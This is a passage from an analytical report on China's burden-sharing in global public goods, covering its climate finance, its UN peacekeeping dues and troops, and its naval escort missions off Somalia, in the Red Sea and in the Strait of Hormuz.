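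Beijing does not seem to have updated the figure. *COP31｜夏应显介绍中国应对气候变化新进展* (陶, 2026), a Beijing News article, reports on a speech by Xia Yingxian, who heads the environment ministry's climate department, at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Xia cited 60 cooperation documents with 46 developing countries and 20,000 sets of solar equipment donated to seven African countries, but gave no sum of money.

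The World Resources Institute (WRI), an American environmental think-tank, made its own estimate in *China's International Climate-Related Finance Provision and Mobilization for South-South Cooperation*. It adds up four kinds of money:

- public grants and loans that go directly from China to another country
- public money that passes through development banks and international funds
- export credits, which help a foreign buyer to pay for Chinese goods
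- private finance that the public money mobilised

The OECD uses the same four headings for rich donors, so a comparison is reasonable. Argus Media reported that WRI's total for China from 2013 to 2022 was $45 billion, equivalent to 6.1% of the rich countries' climate finance. That percentage is consistent with the OECD's annual totals for the decade, which add up to about $738 billion.

| Count | Years | What it includes | Average per year |
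|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2016–24 | "Provided and mobilised" project funds, method unclear | Under $3bn |
| WRI, for China | 2013–22 | The four kinds of money above | $4.5bn |
| OECD, for rich donors | 2013–22 | The same four kinds | About $74bn |

The gap between the first two rows has several possible causes. WRI's period starts three years earlier and includes some years of higher lending, since China's direct climate lending declined after 2016. WRI also counts export credits and development-bank money, which Ding's total may not include.

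Over that decade China's economy averaged a little over a quarter the size of the donors' economies combined, but it provided 6% as much climate finance. Relative to the size of its economy, it paid roughly a fifth of what they did. This rough calculation ignores that people in China are poorer on average than people in the donor countries. Olson and Zeckhauser described a similar pattern, in which smaller allies contribute disproportionately little, but China's economy is larger than that of every donor except the United States.

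None of these totals separates grants from loans, so none measures what any country gave up. Reuters found in 2024 that most global climate finance consists of loans, some at market rates that send billions back to rich countries. Counting only grants would lower both the rich countries' figure and China's, but nobody can say by how much for China without a breakdown of Ding's total.

### Baku, Belém and Antalya

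The main task at Baku was to agree a new target to replace the old one of $100 billion a year. The EU and the United States wanted better-off developing countries, especially China, to contribute too. The final decision set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". It encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily, including through South-South cooperation, and states that nothing in these provisions affects any country's status.

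Another clause lets countries count all climate lending by multilateral development banks towards the goal. China is a shareholder in several of these banks, and the largest in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Chinese capital can therefore help reach the $300 billion, though China is not obliged to pay any of it. Beijing had wanted a much larger sum from rich countries, but it got the outcome it wanted on its own obligations. The Chinese state-run news site Huanqiu credits Beijing with a key role in reaching the finance deal.

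In 2025 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from international climate cooperation, making the largest economy an unlikely contributor. Under the payment rule, China's contribution should matter more when fewer countries contribute. Carbon Brief (2025) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted COP30 in Belém that November, urged Ding to join financing initiatives for the climate transition. China said fairly little about its contributions that year. Wang Yi told the Guardian in Belém that China would provide more money to vulnerable countries, but also said, "We don't want to take the lead alone." Dialogue Earth, which relays the interview, identifies him as the foreign minister, but the speaker seems more likely to be a Chinese climate adviser with the same name.

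At Antalya a year later, Vice-President Han Zheng told leaders that developed countries should "fulfill their climate finance commitments". Xinhua's *Chinese VP attends COP31 Antalya Leaders' Summit* (2026) mentions no Chinese sum. The same day, at a forum on South-South cooperation, Han promised lighting over the next five years for 50,000 African households without electricity, 100 villages to demonstrate clean stoves, and a training programme, according to Xinhua's *Chinese VP urges Global South solidarity to achieve green development* (2026). He said that China would help "to the best of its capability", which leaves China to judge how much it can do.

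Even the lighting may not be new. According to Global Times' *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path*, the "Africa Solar Belt" project, which China launched in 2023, had reached nearly 20,000 African households, and officials already expected it to reach 50,000 by 2027. The Antalya promise could be a second batch of 50,000 or the original promise with a later deadline.

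At the summit, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Delegates also did not settle on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation (protection against the effects of warming), according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). China was ready to accept the pact despite some misgivings about the text. Its delegate said that this would send a positive signal of unity, but sided with the developing countries that complained about the lack of money, according to ABC Color's *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31* (2026). This position was easy for China to take, since the pact asked for nothing binding from it. Countries did agree on rules for talks in 2027 and 2028 on the finance article of the Paris Agreement, including the obligations of developed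 countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

### Are cheap solar panels a bigger gift?

Beijing's defenders can make a better case from China's exports than from its grants. China's factories have made solar panels, batteries and electric cars so cheap that poor countries now buy them without anyone's help. Reuters used customs data to value Chinese clean-technology exports to developing countries in 2025 and added an estimated $40 billion of Chinese direct investment in clean-technology projects there. The estimated total was $132 billion, compared with $137 billion of climate finance from all rich donors in 2024.

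Reuters warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. I think comparing the $132 billion with aid is misleading, because most of that sum is money customers paid China.

The effect on emissions is a fairer measure. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Helsinki research group, calculates that the 2025 exports will avoid 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year once installed, about as much as France emits. The 2026 exports were on course to avoid 337 million. Both estimates depend on what the buyers would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Some would have bought more expensive panels elsewhere, and some would have burned more gas.

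Even with a large discount for that, trade far exceeds the donations. Pakistan alone imported 17 gigawatts of Chinese solar equipment in 2025. If each of China's 20,000 donated sets were 500 watts, which is a generous assumption, they would total about 10 megawatts, so Pakistan bought around 1,700 times as much in one year. Ethiopia banned imports of combustion-engine cars in 2024, mainly to cut its fuel bill. "No one in Ethiopia is asking COP to pay for any of this", said Mathias Larsen of the London School of Economics, who built the investment database that Reuters used.

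Whether this makes China a provider depends on which part of the transaction one considers. The electricity from a panel is a private good that the household has paid for, but the avoided emissions are a public good for the whole world. Lower prices benefit almost as many people, since each large order helps factories make the next panel more cheaply.

Chinese taxpayers and shareholders have also, in effect, covered part of the cost for foreign buyers, because Beijing subsidised these industries heavily and carmakers have been fighting a price war. The amount is unknown, and it was a by-product of a policy meant to make China dominant in the industries of the future. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who has followed China at the UN talks for years, approvingly describes the approach as something "you can align" with an economic agenda.

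That alignment makes the exports weak evidence of China's willingness to carry a burden. In the payment rule, S is so large that China would have built the factories even if there were no climate problem. Portugal's troops in Angola likewise strengthened NATO while serving Portugal's own interests. Whatever the motive, China's factories have probably done more good for the climate than its aid has. But the aid is a better guide to what China will do when there is no profit in it.

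Trade also doesn't meet needs that have no paying customer, such as those of a village that has lost its harvest to a flood. Only grants can cover that kind of loss. By the end of COP31, 119 developing countries had sent 176 requests, worth about $2.8 billion, to the UN's fund for damage from climate disasters.

Rich countries are in an awkward position to complain, because they have trade barriers against the same products. The United States charges tariffs of more than 100% on Chinese electric cars. Chinese state media emphasize this, and their criticism is reasonable, although poor countries can still buy these products.

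### Payment on its own terms

China consistently decides for itself how much climate money to give and what counts towards it, and it mostly deals with one government at a time. While COP31 delegates in Antalya were arguing over adaptation finance, China pledged $22.5 million to help Peru with the effects of El Niño on the sidelines of a separate Asia-Pacific summit, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). Its largest deal at COP31 may have been a memorandum with Turkey on renewable energy worth about $15 billion, which Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists among the investments and financing that Turkey secured.

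Other donors like bilateral deals too, because the recipient knows who provided the money. But the rich countries have also accepted a collective target and a duty to report what they provide, so outsiders can add up the sums and complain about any shortfall, as they did when donors met the $100 billion goal for 2020 two years late. China has never said how much it would pay by when, so nobody can make the same complaint about it.

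The size of the sums can't explain China's reluctance to make a fixed commitment, since $4.5 billion a year would be trivial for its treasury. The more likely obstacle is D, the harm from a precedent. Once Beijing accepts a formula for climate finance, other governments will use it to calculate the next bill and will ask why China still claims developing-country status elsewhere. Its reluctance is therefore partly about that status and may be weaker on issues where the status isn't involved. China pays its binding share of the UN budget, but for more than thirty years it has refused to let others set its share of climate finance, where the recipients are grateful and nobody retaliates.

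## What does China give to United Nations peacekeeping?

China's largest compulsory payment to the UN goes to peacekeeping. China also sends soldiers and, as a permanent member of the Security Council, votes on every mission.

### From enemy to contributor

Communist China's first encounter with soldiers under the UN flag was fighting them in the Korean War. In 1967 it declared that it was "not at all interested in sitting in the United Nations" (Coutaz 2021, *China's Evolving Role in the United Nations*). After it took over the Chinese seat from Taiwan's government in 1971, it treated peacekeeping as foreign interference. Between 1971 and 1976 the Security Council held 158 votes on all subjects, and China took no part in 46 of them.

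China began to vote for peacekeeping resolutions in 1981 and to help pay for missions in 1982. It sent five military observers to the Middle East in 1990. In 1992 it sent 400 army engineers to Cambodia, its first unit under UN command, and it later sent a second batch. It had 49 people in UN missions in 1999 and 1,013 in 2005.

China's main objection was to missions that host governments had not agreed to. Courtney Fung of the University of Hong Kong notes in a brief of about 2016 for the United States Institute of Peace that China continued to abstain on such missions in the 1990s, including over Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. It did vote to send troops to Somalia in 1992, because Somalia no longer had a government that could agree or refuse. Fung counts two 1999 resolutions on East Timor as China's first votes for non-consensual missions. That label is debatable, because Indonesia, which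 occupied the territory, had accepted a foreign force a few days before the first vote, though under heavy American and international financial pressure.

China has sometimes blocked UN missions that the host government wanted. In January 1997 it vetoed a team of observers for Guatemala's peace agreement, and in February 1999 it vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia. Both countries had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China allowed the Guatemala mission ten days later, after quiet diplomacy, but the Macedonia force had to leave.

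### The bill

An assessed contribution is the share of a UN budget that a member is legally bound to pay. The General Assembly sets the shares every three years, based mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer countries. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge on peacekeeping.

China's share of the peacekeeping budget rose from roughly 3% in 2012 to 10.3% in 2017 (Huang 2017, *Peacekeeping Contributor Profile*). It rose from 18.7% in 2024 to 23.8% in 2025 and has stayed at about that level (United Nations, *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*). This is more than China's share of the world economy, about 17%. The rise is poor evidence of growing generosity, because it came mostly from the formula that sets each country's share, as China's economy grew and its discount shrank. Still, Beijing accepted the increase, whereas the United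 States has secured a ceiling of 22% on its regular dues.

In May 2026 UN members began discussing a proposed peacekeeping budget of $5.23 billion for July 2026 to June 2027, 7.5% less than the year before, according to the United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* puts the year's budget at $5.1 billion. Either way, China owes about $1.2 billion. The UN pays countries a standard rate for each soldier, about $1,330 a month when Fung wrote. At that rate China would get back about $25 million a year, so nearly all of its dues are a net cost.

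China has also paid its dues for the UN's regular budget, which funds the headquarters and core staff. On 2 September 2026 the UN's spokesman confirmed that China had paid this year's $641,361,387 in full (Jamiu, *China Pays $641 Million UN Annual Due, US Plans $725 Million Payment*, 2026). But members are supposed to pay early in the year, and on 30 April China still owed $429 million, two-thirds of the total. Jackson Owen, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026), accuses Beijing of praising multilateralism while withholding contributions and supporting budget cuts. "Withholding" is too strong for regular dues that China paid in full by September. Paying late still harms the UN, which can't borrow to cover the gap and has to slow its spending. The payment dates alone don't show whether China paid late to manage its cash or to remind the UN who funds it.

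The United States owes far more, about $5 billion by the UN's count, of which over $2 billion is for the regular budget and around $3 billion for peacekeeping (Mosquera, *ONU confirma que China pagó su deuda*, 2026). In August the Trump administration told Congress it intended to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million for operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which would leave more than $4 billion outstanding. A 1994 American law caps the country's peacekeeping payments at 25% of the budget, while the UN bills it for about 26%. At today's rates the cap adds only around $60 million a year to the debt. The rest comes from years when the gap was wider and from decisions not to pay. In October 2025, for example, a UN official said Washington would pay $682 million of the $1.3 billion expected from it for peacekeeping (RTHK, *UN peacekeeping forces to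 be slashed by 25 pct*, 2025).

On compulsory dues, the United States currently looks more like the free rider than China does. Including voluntary donations reverses the comparison. In 2024 the United States gave the UN system more than $14 billion in dues and donations combined, Germany $4.8 billion, Britain $3.1 billion and China $2.5 billion. Germany gave almost twice as much as China, with an economy about a quarter the size. China pays its dues but gives little beyond them, which fits its conduct on climate finance, where contributions are voluntary.

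### A dispute over refunds

The cash shortage has also exposed a rule that benefits China. If the UN bills its members for $100 but receives and spends only $75, its financial rules require it to treat the missing $25 as unspent and credit it to members against their next bills, although it never had the money. Norway's delegate called the result a financial "death spiral" at the May session. China, which is billed for a fifth of the regular budget, would get about $5 of that credit.

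The Secretariat proposed basing credits on money it has collected. China's delegate rejected this as "neither fair nor reasonable" and said the solution was for all members, "in particular, the largest contributor", to pay in full. His objection has some merit, since members who pay would lose refunds because of a shortfall caused by the United States. But the old rule also reduces China's next bill, and it leaves less money for an organisation that had warned it could run out of cash by July.

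### The soldiers

On 28 February 2026 China had 1,661 uniformed people in UN missions, ranking eighth in the world and first among the Security Council's permanent members, according to the United Nations' *Uniformed Personnel Contributing Countries by Ranking* (2026). France had 609, Britain 251, Russia 56 and the United States 20, so China sent nearly twice as many as the other four combined. Chinese officials often repeat this comparison, but it is a low standard because the other four have mostly left UN peacekeeping to poorer countries. China, with an army of about two million, supplies 3.5% of the UN's peacekeepers, while Rwanda, a country of around 14 million people, sends 4,405.

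China has risen in the UN ranking of peacekeeping contributors while sending fewer people, because other countries cut faster. It was twelfth with 2,510 in March 2017, tenth with 2,258 in March 2023 and eighth with 1,877 in September 2025. When the American funding shortfall forced the UN to send troops home, China's numbers fell by about 12% between September and February, while Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh each lost a quarter or more of theirs. UN and other peacekeepers worldwide numbered 78,633 at the end of 2025, less than half the 2016 figure, according to The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026).

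More of China's peacekeepers are about to lose their posts. In 2025, after American pressure, the Council voted unanimously to end the force in Lebanon, where more than a quarter of China's peacekeepers serve, at the end of 2026. China voted for the decision, but in May 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the Council needed to revisit it, according to Reuters' *China says UN should revisit Lebanon peacekeeping mission decision* (2026).

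The quality of China's contingents partly makes up for the numbers. For two decades China mostly sent engineers, medical teams and transport units, which Fung calls "hard-to-source enabler troops" because many poorer armies have few to spare. Other countries' infantry can't operate unless someone builds the roads and runs the hospital. From 2013 China also sent its own infantry to Mali and South Sudan, and it later added helicopters. Its peacekeepers' current tasks include clearing mines, protecting civilians and giving medical care, according to a Chinese official quoted by Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster. The Chinese army has not fought a major war since 1979, and Huang lists experience of logistics, foreign terrain and working alongside other armies among the benefits it gains from peacekeeping.

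In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised the UN a standby force of 8,000 troops, a fifth of the 40,000 that some fifty countries pledged at the same summit. Earlier, China had offered only a 525-strong engineering battalion, a small medical unit and two transport companies. A standby force is a promise to be ready if asked, and it requires little of China until the UN calls on it, so the 8,000 should not count as peacekeepers provided. China's actual deployment has fallen by about 40% since 2016, when Fung counted 2,833 troops. Some of the decline is due to the UN closing large missions and opening few new ones.

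### South Sudan

South Sudan offers both the strongest case for China as a security provider and the strongest reason to suspect its motives. When the country became independent in 2011, it took most of Sudan's oil with it. The state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation held 40% of a joint venture developing the fields, and South Sudan supplied around 5% of China's oil imports, according to Huang. In December 2013, fighting broke out between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and those loyal to his former deputy, Riek Machar. It soon reached the oil regions in the north, and Chinese companies evacuated workers.

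The Council raised the mission's ceiling to 12,500 troops, then rewrote its mandate in May 2014. Diplomats told reporters that China had pressed for the new mandate to cover the oil industry and had offered an infantry battalion. The resolution made protecting civilians the mission's first task. Peacekeepers were to deter violence in high-risk places, including schools, places of worship, hospitals and "the oil installations", particularly when the government could not or would not provide security. So China got the oilfields into the mandate, but as places where civilians needed protection. A spokesperson for the mission later said that peacekeepers would protect oil workers "but not the refinery or pipeline or storage tanks".

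China was also arming one side, Kiir's government. In mid-2014 the state-owned weapons maker Norinco delivered a shipment, reportedly part of a $38 million deal. After an outcry, China said it would stop selling arms to South Sudan. Huang describes a wider frustration among people working with Chinese peacekeepers in Africa, who could learn little about China's military dealings with the host governments.

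China committed a 700-strong infantry battalion in September 2014, the first whole infantry battalion it had sent to a UN mission, and most of it arrived early the next year. It was based in South Sudan's capital, Juba, hundreds of kilometres from the oilfields, which suggests that the soldiers were not there to guard Chinese oil facilities. They could still serve Chinese business by helping to keep the country stable.

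In July 2016, Kiir's and Machar's forces fought each other in Juba for four days. Tens of thousands of displaced people were sheltering in camps beside the UN base. On 10 July a rocket-propelled grenade hit a Chinese armoured vehicle guarding one of the camps and killed two soldiers. The next day government soldiers stormed a hotel compound about a kilometre from the base, where they killed a South Sudanese journalist and raped aid workers. The victims called the UN for help, but every contingent at the base declined to go.

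Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, led the UN's investigation. He found that Chinese troops had abandoned some of their defensive positions at a camp at least twice. He also found confused command and a risk-averse attitude among the Chinese, Ethiopian, Nepalese and Indian contingents, which together had more than 1,800 infantry at the base. China's government defended its soldiers. The Chinese troops performed poorly, but singling them out would be unfair, since no contingent did what the mandate required.

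China kept its battalion in South Sudan after the deaths, and ten years later the mission there still has more Chinese peacekeepers than any other. But when the Council voted in August 2016 to add a 4,000-strong force to restore order in Juba, China abstained, arguing that the host government's agreement was needed. China and Russia also abstained on the latest renewal of the mission, whose mandate includes monitoring human rights. The renewal passed with 13 votes and cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 12,500, according to bne IntelliNews' *UN Security Council extends South Sudan peacekeeping mission*.

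### Mali

China sent about 170 infantry to Mali from the end of 2013 to guard the UN mission's eastern headquarters in Gao, along with engineers and medics. Jihadist groups frequently attacked the mission, and more than 300 of its peacekeepers died over ten years. One of them was a Chinese sergeant, Shen Liangliang, killed on 31 May 2016 when militants fired on the camp at Gao. Al-Qaeda's North African branch claimed the attack.

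China again stayed, and had 398 troops in Mali the following March. *China's presence in Africa* notes that they left in December 2023, after Mali's military junta told the UN to go. Huang counted 18 Chinese deaths in all UN missions by April 2017, while the official quoted by Capital FM counts 17 service members, a figure that probably leaves out police. These losses are small for more than thirty years of peacekeeping, but Mali and Juba show that Beijing will keep troops in place after a few deaths.

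### Do the soldiers follow the investment?

Critics suspect that China sends peacekeepers where it has money at stake. Huang doubts that China needs deployments to gain access to resources, though he accepts that stability helps Chinese companies. Fung lists national interests alongside military experience and reputation. Comparing where the soldiers are with where China has business interests gives a rough check. The personnel figures below come from Huang for 2017 and from the United Nations' *Contribution of Uniformed Personnel to UN by Country, Mission, and Personnel Type* (2026). The judgements about business interests are approximate.

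| Mission | March 2017 | February 2026 | Major Chinese business interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 1,061 | 874 | Yes, oil |
| Lebanon | 417 | 471 | No |
| Mali | 398 | 0 | No |
| Darfur (Sudan) | 235 | Closed | Yes, oil in Sudan |
| DR Congo | 234 | 13 | Yes, copper and cobalt |
| Liberia | 142 | Closed | Some, iron ore |
| Abyei (between Sudan and South Sudan) | 0 | 282 | Yes, oil nearby |
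| All others | 23 | 21 | Mixed |
| **Total** | **2,510** | **1,661** | |

About 61% of China's peacekeepers in 2017, and 70% in 2026, were in places marked "yes". These shares seem to support the critics, but they fall to 32% and 37% without South Sudan. The Congo is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because Chinese companies own much of its copper and cobalt mining, yet China's contingent there has almost disappeared. Its engineers and medics were in the east, far from the main mines in the south, and left as the UN closed its bases in their province. Lebanon doesn't fit the critics' view either, since it has hundreds of Chinese soldiers but little Chinese investment.

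A better test would compare the missions China joined with those it turned down, taking into account what the UN had asked for, but those requests are mostly private. China also can't send peacekeepers where the Council has created no mission, and wars in countries with oil or minerals may attract missions for other reasons. Commercial interests seem to affect China's diplomacy more clearly than its troop deployments. *China's presence in Africa* reports that Beijing was more involved in mediation where its commercial interests were high, and cites Darfur as an example. Oil seems to help explain China's battalion in South Sudan, but not the overall pattern of its troop deployments.

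Peacekeepers sent partly for oil can still provide a public good, because they protect civilians in guarded camps just as well when China also wants the oil wells to reopen. But China benefits too, as it does from its solar exports, which makes it harder to tell how much it would contribute otherwise.

### Trimming the human-rights work

China has used the UN's budget talks to weaken the human-rights work it helps pay for. The General Assembly's budget committee normally decides by consensus, so a determined member can demand concessions before letting the whole package pass. In 2018 diplomats told reporters that China and Russia were trying to cut human-rights posts from peacekeeping missions. That spring the committee also dropped funding for a senior post in the Secretary-General's office, whose holder was meant to make the whole UN respond to signs of mass abuse. In 2025 the International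 Service for Human Rights, a Geneva campaign group, accused both governments of leading repeated attempts since 2019 to defund such work.

The talks are mostly private, so the evidence comes from diplomats and campaigners who oppose the cuts. Their accounts are credible because they fit Beijing's public position that missions have too many tasks and should concentrate on political settlements and development. Other governments want savings too, and the United States has recently pushed harder than anyone for a smaller budget.

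China probably did not choose these posts to save money, since human-rights officers are a small part of a mission's staff. Their reports are a more likely reason. An officer in South Sudan who documents what government soldiers did to civilians is treating a state's conduct at home as the UN's business, and Beijing fears that precedent because of Xinjiang.

### What consent leaves untested

Peacekeeping shows that China will pay a large bill under a formula it doesn't control, put soldiers under foreign command and accept some deaths, all of which would be useful in any joint security effort. But host governments agreed to nearly all of these missions, so China had little retaliation to fear. The rebels and jihadists who shot at Chinese troops could not close a market to China or fire a missile at it.

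China has also supported force against armed groups when the host government wanted it. In March 2013 it voted for a UN brigade with orders to "neutralise" rebels in eastern Congo, a mandate far more forceful than the passive peacekeeping of the Cold War. The Congolese government had asked for help against rebels it could not defeat. South Sudan offers a small test of whether China will support measures against a host government. China abstained in July 2018 when the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the country by nine votes, the minimum needed. It had about a thousand peacekeepers there, and so had more reason than most members to want fewer weapons that could be used against them.

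## What has China's navy done to keep sea lanes open?

Warships on the high seas don't need a government's permission, as peacekeepers do when they enter a country. This means China's navy could provide security abroad more easily than its army without breaking the doctrine of non-interference. Attackers have threatened China's trade in three places since 2008. China has escorted thousands of merchant ships past Somali pirates. It did much less when the Houthis, the movement that controls north-western Yemen, fired on ships in the Red Sea from late 2023. It has left others to secure the Strait of Hormuz since Iran closed it in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

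### Pirates off Somalia

In 2008 Somali pirates hijacked more than forty ships, many of them in the Gulf of Aden, on the route from Asia to the Suez Canal. Somalia's transitional government had no navy able to stop them and asked for help. That June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1816, which let foreign navies enter Somalia's territorial waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it authorized only states that the Somali government had named to the Secretary-General in advance. It also specified that the resolution applied only to Somalia and created no customary law. In December the Council extended the authority to operations on Somali soil.

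China voted for both resolutions, which met all the conditions of its doctrine, including the host state's consent. Its navy hardly needed them, because any state may seize a pirate vessel on the high seas and the escort route runs mostly through international waters. Beijing still presented the mission as support for the Security Council, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Continues Gulf of Aden Security Mission by Dispatching 49th Fleet*. Somalia let the authority to enter its waters lapse in March 2022, but the Chinese patrols continued.

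Beijing also had its own reasons to act. In November 2008 pirates seized a Chinese fishing boat, the *Tianyu No. 8*. On 17 December pirates boarded a Chinese cargo ship, the *Zhenhua 4*, whose crew fought them off with improvised weapons until a Malaysian navy helicopter arrived. Nine days later two Chinese destroyers and a supply ship left for the Gulf of Aden.

China's navy did not join Combined Task Force 151, the American-led force set up in January 2009, or the European Union and NATO missions. It said it would not take orders from foreign commanders, and Beijing accepts foreign command only from the UN. Joining would also have let the US Navy watch Chinese crews at work and tied China to decisions made by US allies.

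China's navy never operated entirely separately from the others. Its officers attended the other navies' coordination meetings in Bahrain, and from 2012 China coordinated its convoy timetable with those of India and Japan. In October 2009 pirates seized a Chinese bulk carrier, the *De Xin Hai*, far from the convoy route, and reportedly released it for a ransom of about $4 million. China then proposed dividing the waters into zones for different navies, but this did not happen. It also discussed taking a turn as chairman of the Bahrain meetings, but never chaired them.

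The method of protection affects who benefits. The international forces mainly patrolled a recommended corridor, which made every ship in it safer. China mainly ran convoys, in which merchant ships applied for a place, gathered at a fixed point and crossed the gulf beside a warship. A convoy is not strictly a public good, since the navy can turn a ship away. At first China gave priority to Chinese vessels, including those from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and to ships carrying UN food aid. But the mission clearly benefited others, since China soon accepted foreign ships too, and Chinese officials later said that they made up about half of the total.

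China has kept up its escort patrols in the Gulf of Aden for almost eighteen years. Each task force consists of a destroyer, a frigate and a supply ship, and the 49th sailed on 12 August 2026, according to Global Times' *PLA Navy's 49th escort taskforce departs for Gulf of Aden, Somalia waters* (2026). In the first decade, Chinese warships escorted more than 6,600 vessels, or about 660 a year. The total has since passed 7,000, The Maritime Executive reports, but the pace has varied widely. The 47th task force escorted only 102 vessels in 368 days, mostly because Somali piracy collapsed after 2012, thanks to naval patrols, armed guards on merchant ships and prosecutions.

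The 48th task force escorted 423 vessels in 378 days, according to China Military Online's *48th Chinese naval escort taskforce returns to Qingdao* (2026). Its tour coincided with the war in the Gulf, which may have made shipowners more eager for an escort.

### Training and a base

The navy kept sending ships when pirates were scarce, which suggests that training had become a large part of the purpose. Chinese state television described the escorts as the navy's longest-running and most extensive overseas operation (Liang 2026, *Far-sea capabilities on display*). The 48th task force also took part in exercises off South Africa and Pakistan, joined a parade in Seychelles and called at ports in Bangladesh, Myanmar and Malaysia. In 2015 ships from an earlier task force evacuated Chinese and foreign citizens from Yemen. From late 2013 China also sent submarines to the Indian Ocean and described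 at least one as part of the escort mission, although submarines are of little use against pirates in small boats.

The mission gave China a reason to open its first overseas military base. Its ships had been buying fuel and food in commercial ports around the Gulf of Aden. In August 2017 China opened a permanent base in Djibouti, on the strait between the gulf and the Red Sea, a few miles from the largest American base in Africa. Beijing calls it a support facility for escorts, peacekeeping and humanitarian work. Chinese marines held live-fire drills there within weeks, and the navy later added a pier long enough for its biggest ships. Djibouti's government agreed to the base and its uses, and receives rent.

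The payment rule therefore favours sending ships to the waters off Somalia even if they barely reduce the danger. The side gains (S) were large, retaliation (R) was almost nil because pirates could not hit back at China's economy, and the Security Council had limited the precedent to Somalia.

### The Red Sea, 2023–25

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. Most big container lines sent their ships around Africa, which made voyages between China and Europe longer and more expensive. In December the United States announced a naval coalition, Operation Prosperity Guardian, and in January 2024 it and Britain began bombing Houthi targets. The EU started a purely defensive mission, Aspides, in February.

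China joined none of the naval missions protecting ships in the Red Sea, although its task force was already in the neighbouring Gulf of Aden. When a relief force sailed in February 2024, the defence ministry called it a routine rotation unrelated to events in the Red Sea. In November 2023 the Pentagon said that three Chinese warships had failed to respond when armed men boarded the tanker *Central Park*, which an American destroyer freed. A small Chinese container line, Sea Legend, advertised naval escorts for its own ships in the Red Sea, so the navy seems to have protected some Chinese trade there. There is no public report of a Chinese warship shooting down a Houthi missile or drone. The EU's Operation Aspides says that in its first thirty months it supported 2,260 commercial vessels and intercepted 19 drones, 12 unmanned boats and four missiles.

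Chinese ships also had an assurance from the Houthis, as a senior Houthi official told a Russian newspaper in January 2024 that Chinese and Russian ships could pass safely. Some ships began to state on their tracking signals that they had Chinese owners or crews. Reuters reported the same month that Chinese officials had asked Iran, the Houthis' main backer, to restrain them, and had warned that harm to China's interests could damage business with Tehran. That request, if it succeeded, would have helped every ship in the Red Sea, while the promise to spare Chinese ships helped only China and may have made other ships more likely targets.

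The promise was also unreliable. In March 2024 the Houthis fired missiles at the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-owned tanker that they described as British, and one missile hit it.

On the Houthi attacks, China took a position at the UN between its vote on Somalia and its later vote on Hormuz. On 10 January 2024 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2722, which demanded that the Houthis stop their attacks and noted the right of states to defend their vessels. Eleven members voted for it, while China, Russia, Algeria and Mozambique abstained. The United States and Britain began bombing Yemen about a day later, and China's ambassador then pointed out that the Council had never authorised force against the country. China had again allowed a resolution through, and air strikes it had not approved had followed.

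### Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. It also attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz and reportedly laid mines there. About 20% of the world's oil consumption passes through the strait, according to Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026).

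Iran closed the strait selectively, letting through vessels it considered "non-hostile", and Chinese-owned ships continued to pass in the first weeks. China again had an exemption, this time from a government with which it had close ties.

Trump called for a multinational naval coalition to operate around the strait. China did not join, but its refusal was hardly unusual, since many governments that depend on Washington for their defence made the same choice. American allies including Japan, Germany, France and Britain responded cautiously, and some said openly that they would not join any action to force the strait open. France and Britain did start work on their own missions, and Britain hosted talks among 40 countries on 2 April.

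The loss of Gulf oil was still a serious problem for China, which normally receives 45–50% of its crude imports through Hormuz. Collins (2026), in *China's Strait of Hormuz Oil Security and Escalation Playbook*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, estimated the shortfall at 4–5 million barrels a day. He assumed that China would have bought half of the oil lost to production cuts in Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait (about 7.8 million barrels a day) and to Ukrainian attacks on Russian exports (about 1 million). The shortfall would be 3.6 million at a 40% share and 5.4 million at 60%. The Russian losses are unrelated to Hormuz, and without them a half share comes to just under 4 million.

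China also had about 1.4 billion barrels in storage, equal to 120 days of its total crude imports. Collins thought refiners could use 60–90 days' worth before they had to cut back, and he put the deadline around mid-July. That looks too early on his own numbers, because China had lost less than half of its imports. The usable oil, roughly 700 million to 1 billion barrels, would cover a gap of 4.5 million barrels a day for five to eight months. This helps explain why mid-July passed without any dramatic Chinese move.

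Collins ranked the Communist Party's survival as Beijing's first priority, followed by avoiding a military clash with the United States, winning concessions on Taiwan, chips and trade, and, last, Iran's survival as a partner. He listed 39 things China could do, from drawing on its stocks to sending the navy. One was a joint safe-passage scheme with the US Navy, which he thought credible because the task force in the Gulf of Aden already did similar work. But he thought Beijing's cleverest course might be to tolerate the disruption, reduce its need for oil and let Washington pay for another long war in the Middle East.

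### From "all necessary means" to encouragement

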